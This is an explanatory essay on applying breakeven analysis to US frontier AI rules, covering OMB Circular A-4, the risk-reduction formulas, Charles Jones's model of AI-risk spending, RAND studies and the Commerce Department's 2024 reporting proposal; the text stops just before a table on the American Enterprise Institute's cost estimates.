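# Breakeven Analysis for Frontier AI Regulation

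## What breakeven analysis is and how it would apply to frontier AI rules

Breakeven analysis, which regulators also call threshold analysis, is a way to judge a regulation when nobody can measure its main benefit. The analyst adds up the rule's costs, subtracts the measurable benefits, and works out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover the remaining cost. The result is a target rather than an estimate of the benefit, so someone then has to decide whether the rule is likely to reach it.

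A frontier AI rule imposes a legal duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, for example to test a model before release or report serious incidents. An agency can use staff hours and auditors' fees to make a fair estimate of the compliance cost, which is what firms spend to obey the rule beyond what they would have spent anyway. The main benefit, a lower chance of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, is harder to estimate because there are no past cases from which to calculate the reduction.

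As of December 2026, the binding US rules of this kind are state laws. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The federal government has mostly favored voluntary safeguards. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. The Commerce Department proposed a federal reporting requirement in 2024. Some researchers also want security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

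### Why US agencies weigh costs against benefits

The federal practice rests on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. Lisa Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, explains that agencies have had to assess the costs, benefits and other impacts of their major regulations ever since. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees these assessments and issues guidance on how to do them, mainly in Circular A-4. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews draft rules before agencies publish them.

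Executive Order 12866 has outlasted several changes of government. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, as OIRA's acting head, told agencies that it remains the primary order on regulatory review. Except where a law forbids it, agencies may regulate only on "a reasoned determination that benefits justify costs." Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), the historically independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, must now take part in the review too. So a federal frontier AI rule would probably face OIRA review whichever agency wrote it.

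How much analysis the agency would have to do depends on the size of the rule. According to OMB's *A-4 FAQ*, a full regulatory impact analysis is required when a rule has an annual effect on the economy of 100 million dollars or more, or when it materially harms a sector, jobs, public safety or certain other interests. Benefits, costs or transfers can each meet the 100 million dollar threshold in any one year, but the agency does not add them together. If a rule to prevent a catastrophe costs 50 million dollars a year, its costs fall below the threshold, and whether its benefits reach it depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

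The review has limits. The executive order binds federal agencies, not Congress or state legislatures, so none of the state laws above had to go through the review. Statutes can also require an agency to regulate on other grounds. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) makes this point about the Clean Air Act, in which Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Some agencies' own procedures also allow exceptions. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department's procedures now require either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unwarranted. The department may also adopt a rule with a negative assessment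 if it explains why.

### Benefits without a dollar value, and the two versions of Circular A-4

When analysts can express every effect of a rule in dollars, they can subtract costs from benefits, and the option with the largest net benefit is the most efficient. They can rarely do this for every effect. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to describe the effects they cannot quantify, explain which matter most and why, and use professional judgment to weigh them. If those effects are likely to be important, the agency should run a threshold analysis. For benefits, this means calculating how small the unquantified part could be before the rule's net benefit falls to zero.

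The alternative is to give no dollar value for a rule's benefits, which readers tend to interpret as a value of zero. In a January 2026 rule on emissions from combustion turbines, EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on avoided health damage while it looked for better techniques, because the old figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. As Mondaq recounts, *The New York Times* ran a headline putting EPA's value on human life at "Zero Dollars." EPA had said that it would still quantify the emissions reductions. With those and a cost figure, anyone can calculate how much each ton avoided would have to be worth for a rule to break even. This gives readers more information than omitting the value, without estimating what a ton is actually worth.

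OMB rewrote the Circular in 2023, and its official notice that November stated that the new text superseded and rescinded the 2003 version. The revision kept breakeven analysis and added an illustration that fits frontier AI closely, in which an agency may be able to estimate the damage from some type of catastrophe but not the change in its probability. The agency can then calculate how much a rule would have to reduce that probability to yield positive net benefits. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the final text dropped the draft's statement that relying on a "materially incomplete" monetized analysis could be misleading, but kept a milder warning that such an analysis could be an inadequate summary of net benefits.

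That version lasted a little over a year. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 31, 2025. Section 6(b) directs OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and all its appendices and to reinstate the text of September 17, 2003. OMB's list of memoranda includes one on the change, dated February 12, 2025, and no later one on the subject as of June 24, 2026.

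The 2003 text therefore appears to be in force, and agency practice in late 2026 is consistent with this. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission discounted future savings at 3% and 7% in a November analysis. Those are the two standard rates in the 2003 Circular, but this is weak evidence by itself, since an agency can have its own reasons for using them. Critics also still want relief from the requirement. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) describes the case for an exemption made by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center.

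The change of version affects the inputs to a breakeven analysis more than the method. Both texts recommend the method, and nothing in the 2003 text prevents an agency from solving for a probability, though agencies have lost an official example they could have cited. The 2023 Circular had a default discount rate of 2%, gave agencies more room to count effects outside the United States, and let them account for risk aversion, which gives extra weight to rare disasters. Under the 2003 text, the main analysis covers US citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately.

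Executive Order 14192 also imposes requirements that a breakeven result cannot help a rule meet, because the order counts only costs. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and offset the new costs with savings. Since fiscal year 2026, each agency also has a total cost allowance. If OIRA classed an AI rule costing $50 million as significant, the agency would have to find $50 million in savings elsewhere, however large the catastrophe averted. The order exempts regulations that concern national or homeland security, and an AI rule might qualify. Under Clark's narrow reading of the exemption, however, a benefit-cost analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. OIRA must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip the usual notice and comment or, for other types of rules, that applying the order would be impracticable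 or against the public interest.

### The formulas

The formulas follow from one equation. A rule that lowers the probability of a catastrophe produces an expected benefit each year equal to the fall in probability times the loss that the catastrophe would cause. Add any benefits that the agency can measure directly, and the rule breaks even when the total equals its cost:

(fall in probability × loss) + measured benefits = cost

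Solving for the fall in probability gives the **required risk reduction**:

required risk reduction = (cost − measured benefits) / loss

The cost should include both the compliance cost and the delay cost, which is the value that users and firms lose when a rule makes a model available later. If the measured benefits already exceed the cost, the required risk reduction is zero or negative, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test even if it does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

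The result is an absolute change in probability. If the required reduction in annual probability is 5 percentage points, a rule that lowers it from 8% to 3% is enough. A rule that lowers it from 8% to 7.6% falls far short, even though it removes 5% of the risk in relative terms.

The baseline probability, the chance of the catastrophe in a given year without the rule, allows a further step. Dividing by it gives the effectiveness the rule needs, which is the share of the existing risk that it must remove:

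required effectiveness = required risk reduction / baseline probability

A result above 1 means that the rule cannot break even, because it would have to remove more risk than there is. This is the only case in which one can tell whether the rule could break even without estimating how well it works, although the conclusion still depends on an estimate of the baseline risk.

Often the analyst knows neither number. She can then report every pair that breaks even:

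baseline probability × effectiveness = required risk reduction

These pairs form a curve on a graph of effectiveness against the baseline (a straight line if both axes are logarithmic). The rule is worth its cost above the curve but not below it. Two people whose estimates of the baseline differ tenfold can each use the graph to see how effective the rule would have to be to break even on their own assumptions.

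### Three benchmark losses

The loss in the denominator has to come from somewhere, and for AI there is no agreed figure. Three benchmarks cover a wide range.

The smallest is **1 billion dollars**, the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. A serious industrial accident or a costly cyberattack can cause a loss of this size, and many events on that scale have already happened from causes other than AI.

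The next is **100 billion dollars**, which represents 10,000 deaths at 10 million dollars each. The 10 million is a value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators assign to preventing one expected death, not a price for any particular person. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to reduce a risk slightly, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Agencies use different figures, and the choice directly affects the answer. At 13 million dollars a life, the same 10,000 deaths are a loss of 130 billion dollars, and every required reduction shrinks by almost a quarter.

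The largest benchmark is **$13 trillion**, equivalent to 1.3 million deaths, roughly the US toll of Covid-19. It excludes lost output, illness and deaths abroad. Because the 2003 Circular focuses on US residents, a domestic death toll is the appropriate starting point. None of the three benchmarks represents human extinction, and analysts who include that possibility use far larger losses.

### A rule costing 50 million dollars a year

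A rule that costs $50 million a year and has no measured benefits would break even if it reduced the annual probability of a $1 billion loss by 5 percentage points ($50 million divided by $1 billion). The required reduction is 0.05 percentage points for a $100 billion loss and about 0.0004 percentage points, or 1 in 260,000, for a $13 trillion loss, which is on the scale of Covid-19. This is equivalent to preventing, on average, one $1 billion event every 20 years, one $100 billion event every 2,000 years, or one $13 trillion event every 260,000 years.

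The table shows the effectiveness that the same rule would need at different baselines.

| Baseline probability per year | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| 1% | cannot break even | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | cannot break even | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | cannot break even | cannot break even | 4% |
| 0.001% | cannot break even | cannot break even | 38% |

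If billion-dollar AI accidents are the only concern, the rule can break even only if the chance of an accident without it is at least 5% a year, and that assumes the rule works perfectly. If the loss would be 13 trillion dollars, the rule can break even when that chance is 1 in 100,000, provided it removes well over a third of the risk.

When a rule has other benefits that can be measured, it doesn't have to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much to break even. If the rule also saved firms 10 million dollars a year by catching ordinary software faults, the reduction in risk would have to justify only the remaining 40 million dollars of annual cost, and the three required reductions would fall to 4%, 0.04% and 1 in 325,000.

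If a rule lowers the chance of more than one kind of event, the benefits add up. Suppose it cuts the annual probability of a billion-dollar loss by 1 percentage point and that of a separate 100-billion-dollar loss by 0.02 percentage points. Those reductions are worth 10 million and 20 million dollars a year. To cover the remaining 20 million dollars of annual cost, the rule would need to cut the annual probability of a 13-trillion-dollar loss by 1 in 650,000. The single-loss figures are therefore the most demanding case, because they assume that the benefits of reducing one kind of risk must cover the whole cost.

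The version of the Circular matters when the averted loss would come long after the cost. The figures so far assume that both fall in the same year. Suppose instead that an agency spends 50 million dollars today to lower the chance of a 100-billion-dollar loss 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 7%, that loss has a present value of about 13 billion dollars, and the spending must cut its probability by 0.38 percentage points to break even. The required cut is 0.12 points at 3%, and 0.09 points at the 2% rate in the withdrawn 2023 text. Discounting hardly matters if the main dangers are expected within a few years, but if they are expected decades from now, the reinstated 7% rate requires a cut about four times as large as the 2023 rate did.

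The same arithmetic works for choosing between versions of a rule, where it is often more useful. Suppose a light version costs 10 million dollars a year and a strict one costs 50 million. To justify the additional 40 million against a potential loss of 100 billion dollars, the strict version must cut the annual probability of that loss by 0.04 percentage points more than the light one does. An agency that compares the strict version only with having no rule could easily miss that the light version would provide most of the benefit.

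### Judging whether the reduction is plausible

The required risk reduction is half of the analysis. The other half is judging whether the particular rule would achieve it. Without that judgment, a figure of 0.05% doesn't count for or against the rule.

The size of the loss determines what that judgment involves. With billion-dollar events, much of the argument is about the baseline, that is, whether the chance of an AI accident that large is really one in twenty or more every year. Incident records and insurance losses could in time provide evidence on this, since events of that size might be common enough to count. With a loss of 13 trillion dollars, a rule needs to cut the probability by only 1 in 260,000. Most people who take the danger seriously at all will think the baseline is at least that high, so the argument is mainly about whether the rule works. A rule may fail to achieve even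 that small a cut. A reporting form that no official reads doesn't reduce the probability at all, and a rule that pulls engineers away from safety work to fill in paperwork could even raise it.

Judging plausibility therefore requires working out what a developer would do differently because of the rule, in which accidents that would change the outcome, and what share of the total risk those accidents make up. For example, an audit that would catch one in ten failures of a type that accounts for a fifth of the risk has an effectiveness of 2%. Using the table's figures, that is enough to break even on a $100 billion loss if the baseline risk is at least 2.5% a year, but not if it is 1%. People can dispute each of these inputs, which is better than arguing over whether AI is dangerous in general.

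Breakeven analysis can also be easier for an agency to defend. An agency that based a rule on a point estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to defend that estimate in response to public comments, before OIRA and very likely in court, where judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not explained its choices. With a breakeven analysis, it has to defend only the weaker claim that the true figure is above a threshold. It still has to support that claim. Calculating the required reduction and saying it looks small gives no reason to believe the rule will achieve it.

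## Published estimates of what reducing AI risk is worth

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that value. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford's business school. After writing the paper, he went on leave to Anthropic, an AI developer that frontier AI rules would cover.

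Jones asks how much a country should spend in total on reducing the risk, regardless of who spends it or on which measures. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, have asked what would have to be true for particular kinds of measures to pay for themselves, which is closer to breakeven analysis.

### The Covid-19 comparison and the price of a 1% risk

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, whose mortality risk he puts at roughly 0.3%. People responded by cutting back sharply on economic activity, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

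This comparison can mislead if it is read as the price of avoiding a 0.3% mortality risk, because 0.3% is roughly the death toll that remained after the country gave up 4% of GDP. The benefit of giving up that GDP was the deaths it prevented. At Jones's figures of $10 million per life and $85,000 of GDP per person, 4% of GDP is $3,400 per person. Giving that up breaks even if it lowers the average person's risk of dying by 0.034 percentage points, or about 115,000 deaths in a population of 340 million. Jones does not rely heavily on the analogy either, and grants that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount to give up. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, he found that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

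The second step uses the value of a statistical life directly. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or **$100,000 per person**. This is more than a year's GDP per person, but it buys several decades of remaining life, so it makes sense to pay over several years. If the risk will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones reckons that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be justified.

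Those percentages are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that the spending eliminates the whole risk. Breakeven analysis shows how much of the risk the spending would have to eliminate to justify its cost. Without discounting, spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years costs $85,000 per person, so it breaks even only if it eliminates 85% of a 1% risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person and has to eliminate 8.5% of the same risk to break even.

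The value of a statistical life may also not hold for risks this large, because it is estimated from very small ones. A 1% risk is a thousand times larger than a 1 in 100,000 risk, and people who would pay $100 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each further dollar of spending reduce welfare more as consumption falls.

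### The formula for optimal spending

The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. A single extinction risk comes due at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. If the person survives it, life continues with its usual value. The best amount to spend is the point at which the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that it buys:

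u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Here c is consumption, and u′(c) is the value of a little more of it. The variable x is the amount spent on reducing the risk, and δ′(x) is the change in the probability of extinction when x rises slightly. This change is negative, which is why the equation has a minus sign. V is the value of future life, and β discounts it to the present.

Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to fill with numbers. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, then:

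s / (1 − s) = responsiveness × risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes a risk of 1% over the next two decades. He divides a $10 million value of life by annual consumption per person, about $56,000, to get roughly 180. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

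Decades of research on wages and risk support the 180, and the 1% is cautious by the standards of AI researchers. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The responsiveness of 0.01 has no comparable support. If it were 0.001 instead, the same multiplication would give 0.18% of GDP.

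The full model replaces that single number with an assumption about how the risk declines as spending accumulates. Only part of it can be removed at any price, and each additional year's worth of GDP eliminates a fixed fraction of whatever removable risk is left. In symbols:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

The starting risk is δ₀, the removable share is φ, and n is total spending measured in years of GDP. The fraction ξ (xi) is what Jones calls the effectiveness of spending. It measures how much a given sum reduces the risk, which is different from the effectiveness of a rule.

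In the baseline case the risk is 1%, and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore reduces the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP reduces it to 0.625%. No amount of spending reduces the risk below 0.5%. Jones chose these values to cover a wide range of possibilities and didn't estimate them from data on safety research or regulation.

### The results, and what happens when spending works badly

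At the baseline values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then changes one assumption at a time. Halving either the risk, to 0.5%, or the value of a life, to $5 million, lowers the figure to 8.3%. The figure is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away. Giving modest weight to future generations raises it to 29.5%.

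Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

The average combines the majority of runs, in which a country should spend heavily, with the third in which it should spend nothing. The share of runs with no spending depends on the ranges Jones chose. Because ξ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.99, about half the runs assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate at least half of the removable risk. Someone who doubts that spending can reduce AI risk much would put most of the weight on values near zero, and the share of runs with no spending would then be far larger.

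Optimal spending falls quickly to zero as ξ, the effectiveness of spending, falls. With everything else at its baseline value, Jones's formula gives about 7% of GDP when ξ is 0.2 and zero when ξ is about 0.15 or lower. Jones explains the cutoff with a simple approximation, in which spending is worthwhile only if the product of ξ, the number of years, and the willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk exceeds 1. In the baseline case, that willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing, even though a 1% chance of extinction would remain.

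The figures in this draft, which Jones marked as preliminary, are hard to reconcile with that same willingness to pay. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years totals almost 1.6 years of GDP, but eliminating all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The likely cause is that the equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. The smaller program of 1% of GDP has the same problem. It would remove about 3.3% of the risk over ten years on Jones's baseline assumptions, but it needs to remove 8.5% to break even.

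Counting the cost in all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive relative to its benefit, so at the baseline values the best amount to spend is zero. A tenfold increase in the risk would exactly offset this, so a 10% risk gives the 15.8% of GDP that the draft reports for a 1% risk. A 5% risk gives 8.3%. The median answers in the survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%, although Jones doesn't give the period they cover. The conclusion that a country should spend several percent of its GDP can still hold after this correction, but only for people who think the risk is also several percent.

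The table shows the smallest baseline risk at which any spending would be worthwhile, with half of the risk removable and a ten-year period.

| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | Smallest risk, draft's formula | Smallest risk, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 16% | cannot break even |

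The two columns differ by a factor of ten, but the first column matters as much. The required risk rises almost seventyfold from the top row to the bottom, and we don't yet have evidence to determine which row applies.

The abstract is slightly more cautious in the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in 2025. Jones wrote there that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios, whereas in January Jones had called it "optimal" in most of them.

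### Why the case does not depend on future generations

Jones's baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. This matters for regulation because many arguments about extinction rely on longtermism, the view that the huge number of people who might live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions today. An agency would find it hard to defend a rule on that basis, particularly at the discount rates in the 2003 Circular A-4.

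According to Jones's summary, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against existential risk even with no weight on future generations. The dangers they consider include AI disasters, nuclear war and pandemics. An AI disaster could kill billions of people alive now, and the value of a statistical life already applies to them.

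Shulman and Thornley's argument removes one objection to treating AI catastrophe like other hazards. An official can reject longtermism and still accept that avoiding a 1% chance of everyone dying is worth a lot of money. The argument is about how to value the benefit, so it helps most when there is already some reason to think a measure works.

### RAND's breakeven studies and smaller disasters

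RAND researchers Brian Jackson and David Frelinger start with the measures for addressing AI risk in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). RAND describes an October 2025 report, evidently this one, as exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This is breakeven reasoning, applied to what happens after an accident as well as to prevention.

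The disasters in the earlier report are much smaller than Jones's. According to Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the report used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies for what AI might do. Its scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest fall well below a national or global catastrophe.

For losses at the lower end of that range, counting incidents is more natural than estimating a probability. A rule that costs $50 million a year breaks even if it prevents five $10 million incidents a year, or one $100 million incident every two years. An agency might be able to check such a claim against incident records within a few years.

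Including response also changes the formula. A measure that limits the damage after an accident leaves the probability alone and makes the loss smaller, so it breaks even when:

probability × fall in loss = cost

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion accident. A $50 million emergency response system would have to reduce the damage by $5 billion, or 5%, to pay for itself. A prevention rule at the same price would have to lower the probability from 1% to 0.95%. These reductions are worth the same amount, but an agency may have much better evidence that it can achieve the first, because utilities and hospitals have restored service after failures many times, whatever the cause, while nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes.

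A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, followed in March 2026. This section relies only on a secondhand description of it from a public discussion page, Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026). The page describes the study as a breakeven analysis of whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

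The following calculations are illustrative and are not RAND's. A research program that costs $10 billion in total breaks even if it prevents ten billion-dollar accidents. If the program addresses a single potential loss of $100 billion, it breaks even by lowering the probability of that loss by 10 percentage points over the period in which its results are useful. For a loss of $13 trillion, the required reduction is about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,300. One good method might make every developer's models safer, but a discovery lowers the risk only if developers adopt it, and a grant program doesn't oblige them to.

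### Jackson's four scenarios

In his July 2026 paper, Jackson considers AI's total costs and benefits rather than individual accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems with tightly connected parts, however good the safety devices are. AI agents are now entering many such systems. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become a regular part of the economy, and he describes four hypothetical futures between abundance and extinction.

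| Scenario | What the incidents are like | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional, small and mostly confined to one firm | Large net benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger, with some failures spreading | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption that spreads across sectors | Small net cost |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage, but below global destruction | Large net cost |

All four scenarios assume that AI brings sizable benefits, and they differ only in the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. Jackson attaches no dollar values or probabilities to them. He argues that countries and firms that manage AI risk well could overtake those that develop the technology first. In his illustration, the runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner but suffers 5% less damage from it, which is enough to put the runner-up ahead over time in scenarios 2 and 3.

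A hypothetical example shows why such a small advantage can matter. Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year to a country and incidents cost it $95 billion. Cutting the damage by 5% would almost double the net benefit, from $5 billion to $9.75 billion. If incidents cost $103 billion instead, the same 5% cut would turn a net loss of $3 billion into a net benefit of about $2 billion.

The doubling and the change of sign don't matter for a breakeven analysis, though. A measure that cuts $95 billion of damage by 5% is worth $4.75 billion, whether AI's benefits are $100 billion or $500 billion, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The scenarios are more useful for showing how much a measure's value depends on which future occurs. The same 5% reduction would be worth only $50 million a year in a version of scenario 1 where incidents cost $1 billion.

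The 5% is an assumption, like ξ in Jones's model, and Jackson doesn't claim to have found a policy that achieves it. His scenarios are also global and leave out who gains and who loses, so a US agency would have to work out how much of the damage falls on US residents before using them under the 2003 Circular.

### From the value of safety to the value of a rule

These estimates are large enough to make almost any rule look cheap. On Jones's figures, eliminating a 1% risk of extinction would be worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in total. A rule that costs $50 million a year for ten years, or $500 million in total, would need to remove only 1 part in 68,000 of that risk to break even. This raises the objection that a big enough loss can justify any cost.

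But the $34 trillion is the value of removing the whole risk, and a rule that removes part of the risk is worth only part of that amount. Two rules can cost the same and target the same danger but remove very different amounts of it. Jones's estimate of what safety is worth is the same for both.

Jones's model does link spending to risk, but only for spending in general. Taken literally, the baseline curve implies that $500 million would lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 17 million. Breaking even requires a reduction of about 1 in 7 million, so a rule would have to achieve about two and a half times as much per dollar as the average safety spending in his model. A rule might do far better or far worse than that average, depending on how well it is designed. The curve can't help an agency predict which, because it contains no information about audits, tests or reports.

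Jones also assumes that the spending in the model goes toward reducing the risk, whereas part of the cost of compliance goes to lawyers and record-keeping.

Expert opinion so far gives little help in judging how effective a rule would be. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain. In its Delphi study, which questioned a panel over several rounds, 24 US-based experts considered 11 categories of measures and expressed limited optimism. That should lower confidence in any argument that infers the merits of a rule from the size of the danger alone, although a panel of 24 can't establish that a particular measure would fail.

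Jones also leaves the choice of policy open. He argues that AI companies impose large risks on everyone else and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. One candidate policy is a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. An article on his work (Stanford GSB, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies might not slow down by themselves because each can tell itself that the others will carry on regardless and that it is safer than they are. This is a reason to think that companies spend too little on safety, but it doesn't show whether an audit, a tax or a security standard would be the best response.

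Estimates of the total can also lead agencies to count the same benefit twice. If agencies credit each of five rules with removing a third of a 1% risk, the rules together would appear to remove more risk than exists. If each rule instead removes a third of the risk left by the earlier ones, the first cuts it by 0.33 percentage points and the fifth by less than 0.07. The fifth rule is then worth about a fifth of what it would be worth alone, at the same cost. An agency that uses a figure like Jones's therefore has to set the baseline probability at the risk that remains after existing laws and the companies' own precautions.

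## Reporting to the government: the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The cheapest kind of frontier AI rule only requires developers to tell the government what they are doing. The US Commerce Department proposed one in September 2024. The rule never took effect, but the department published an estimate of the hours firms would spend complying with it, so a breakeven analysis can start from that figure.

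### What developers would have had to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that administers export controls, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS by email if it was training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS noted that virtually no model then in use had crossed the training threshold.

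After each notification, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the company's training activities, who held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around both. They would also have to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about those flaws. BIS was interested in whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

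BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defense. Much of the justification is therefore about military supply. Officials wanted to know which models defense contractors could rely on, and how well those models would withstand attack. In its press release, BIS (2024) said the proposal also aimed to limit misuse by foreign adversaries and non-state actors.

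BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It did not convert the hours into dollars or quantify the benefits.

### What became of the proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had told the department to collect this information. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* recounts. BIS appears not to have finalized the proposal or formally withdrawn it. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later administration could try again without waiting for Congress. The current administration has moved away from such rules, and in May 2025 the department rescinded another Biden-era AI rule because its requirements would have been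 stifling, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

Federal policy has since relied on cooperation. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

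Congress is still discussing compulsory reporting. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a June bill on reporting dangerous capabilities. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports, plans for managing severe risks and outside review. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act was still in committee in September. By December, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand the incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

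### The breakeven on the official hours

At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $750,000 a year. The rule has no measured benefits, but it would break even if it lowered the annual probability of a $1 billion loss by 0.075 percentage points, or 1 in 1,333. The required reduction is about 1 in 133,000 for a $100 billion loss and about 1 in 17 million for a $13 trillion loss.

The rule might not need even these tiny reductions to break even. If the information helped the Defense Department avoid $750,000 a year in bad purchases, the rule would pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. BIS could have tried to estimate that benefit, which was the main reason it gave for the rule.

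### The American Enterprise Institute's higher estimate

Trade groups told BIS that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, collects their objections and tries another way of estimating the burden. Will Rinehart divided the official total among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. He then asked three AI chatbots, each acting as a compliance officer at a covered company, how many hours compliance would take in the first year.

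The table prices each answer at $150 an hour for 15 companies.

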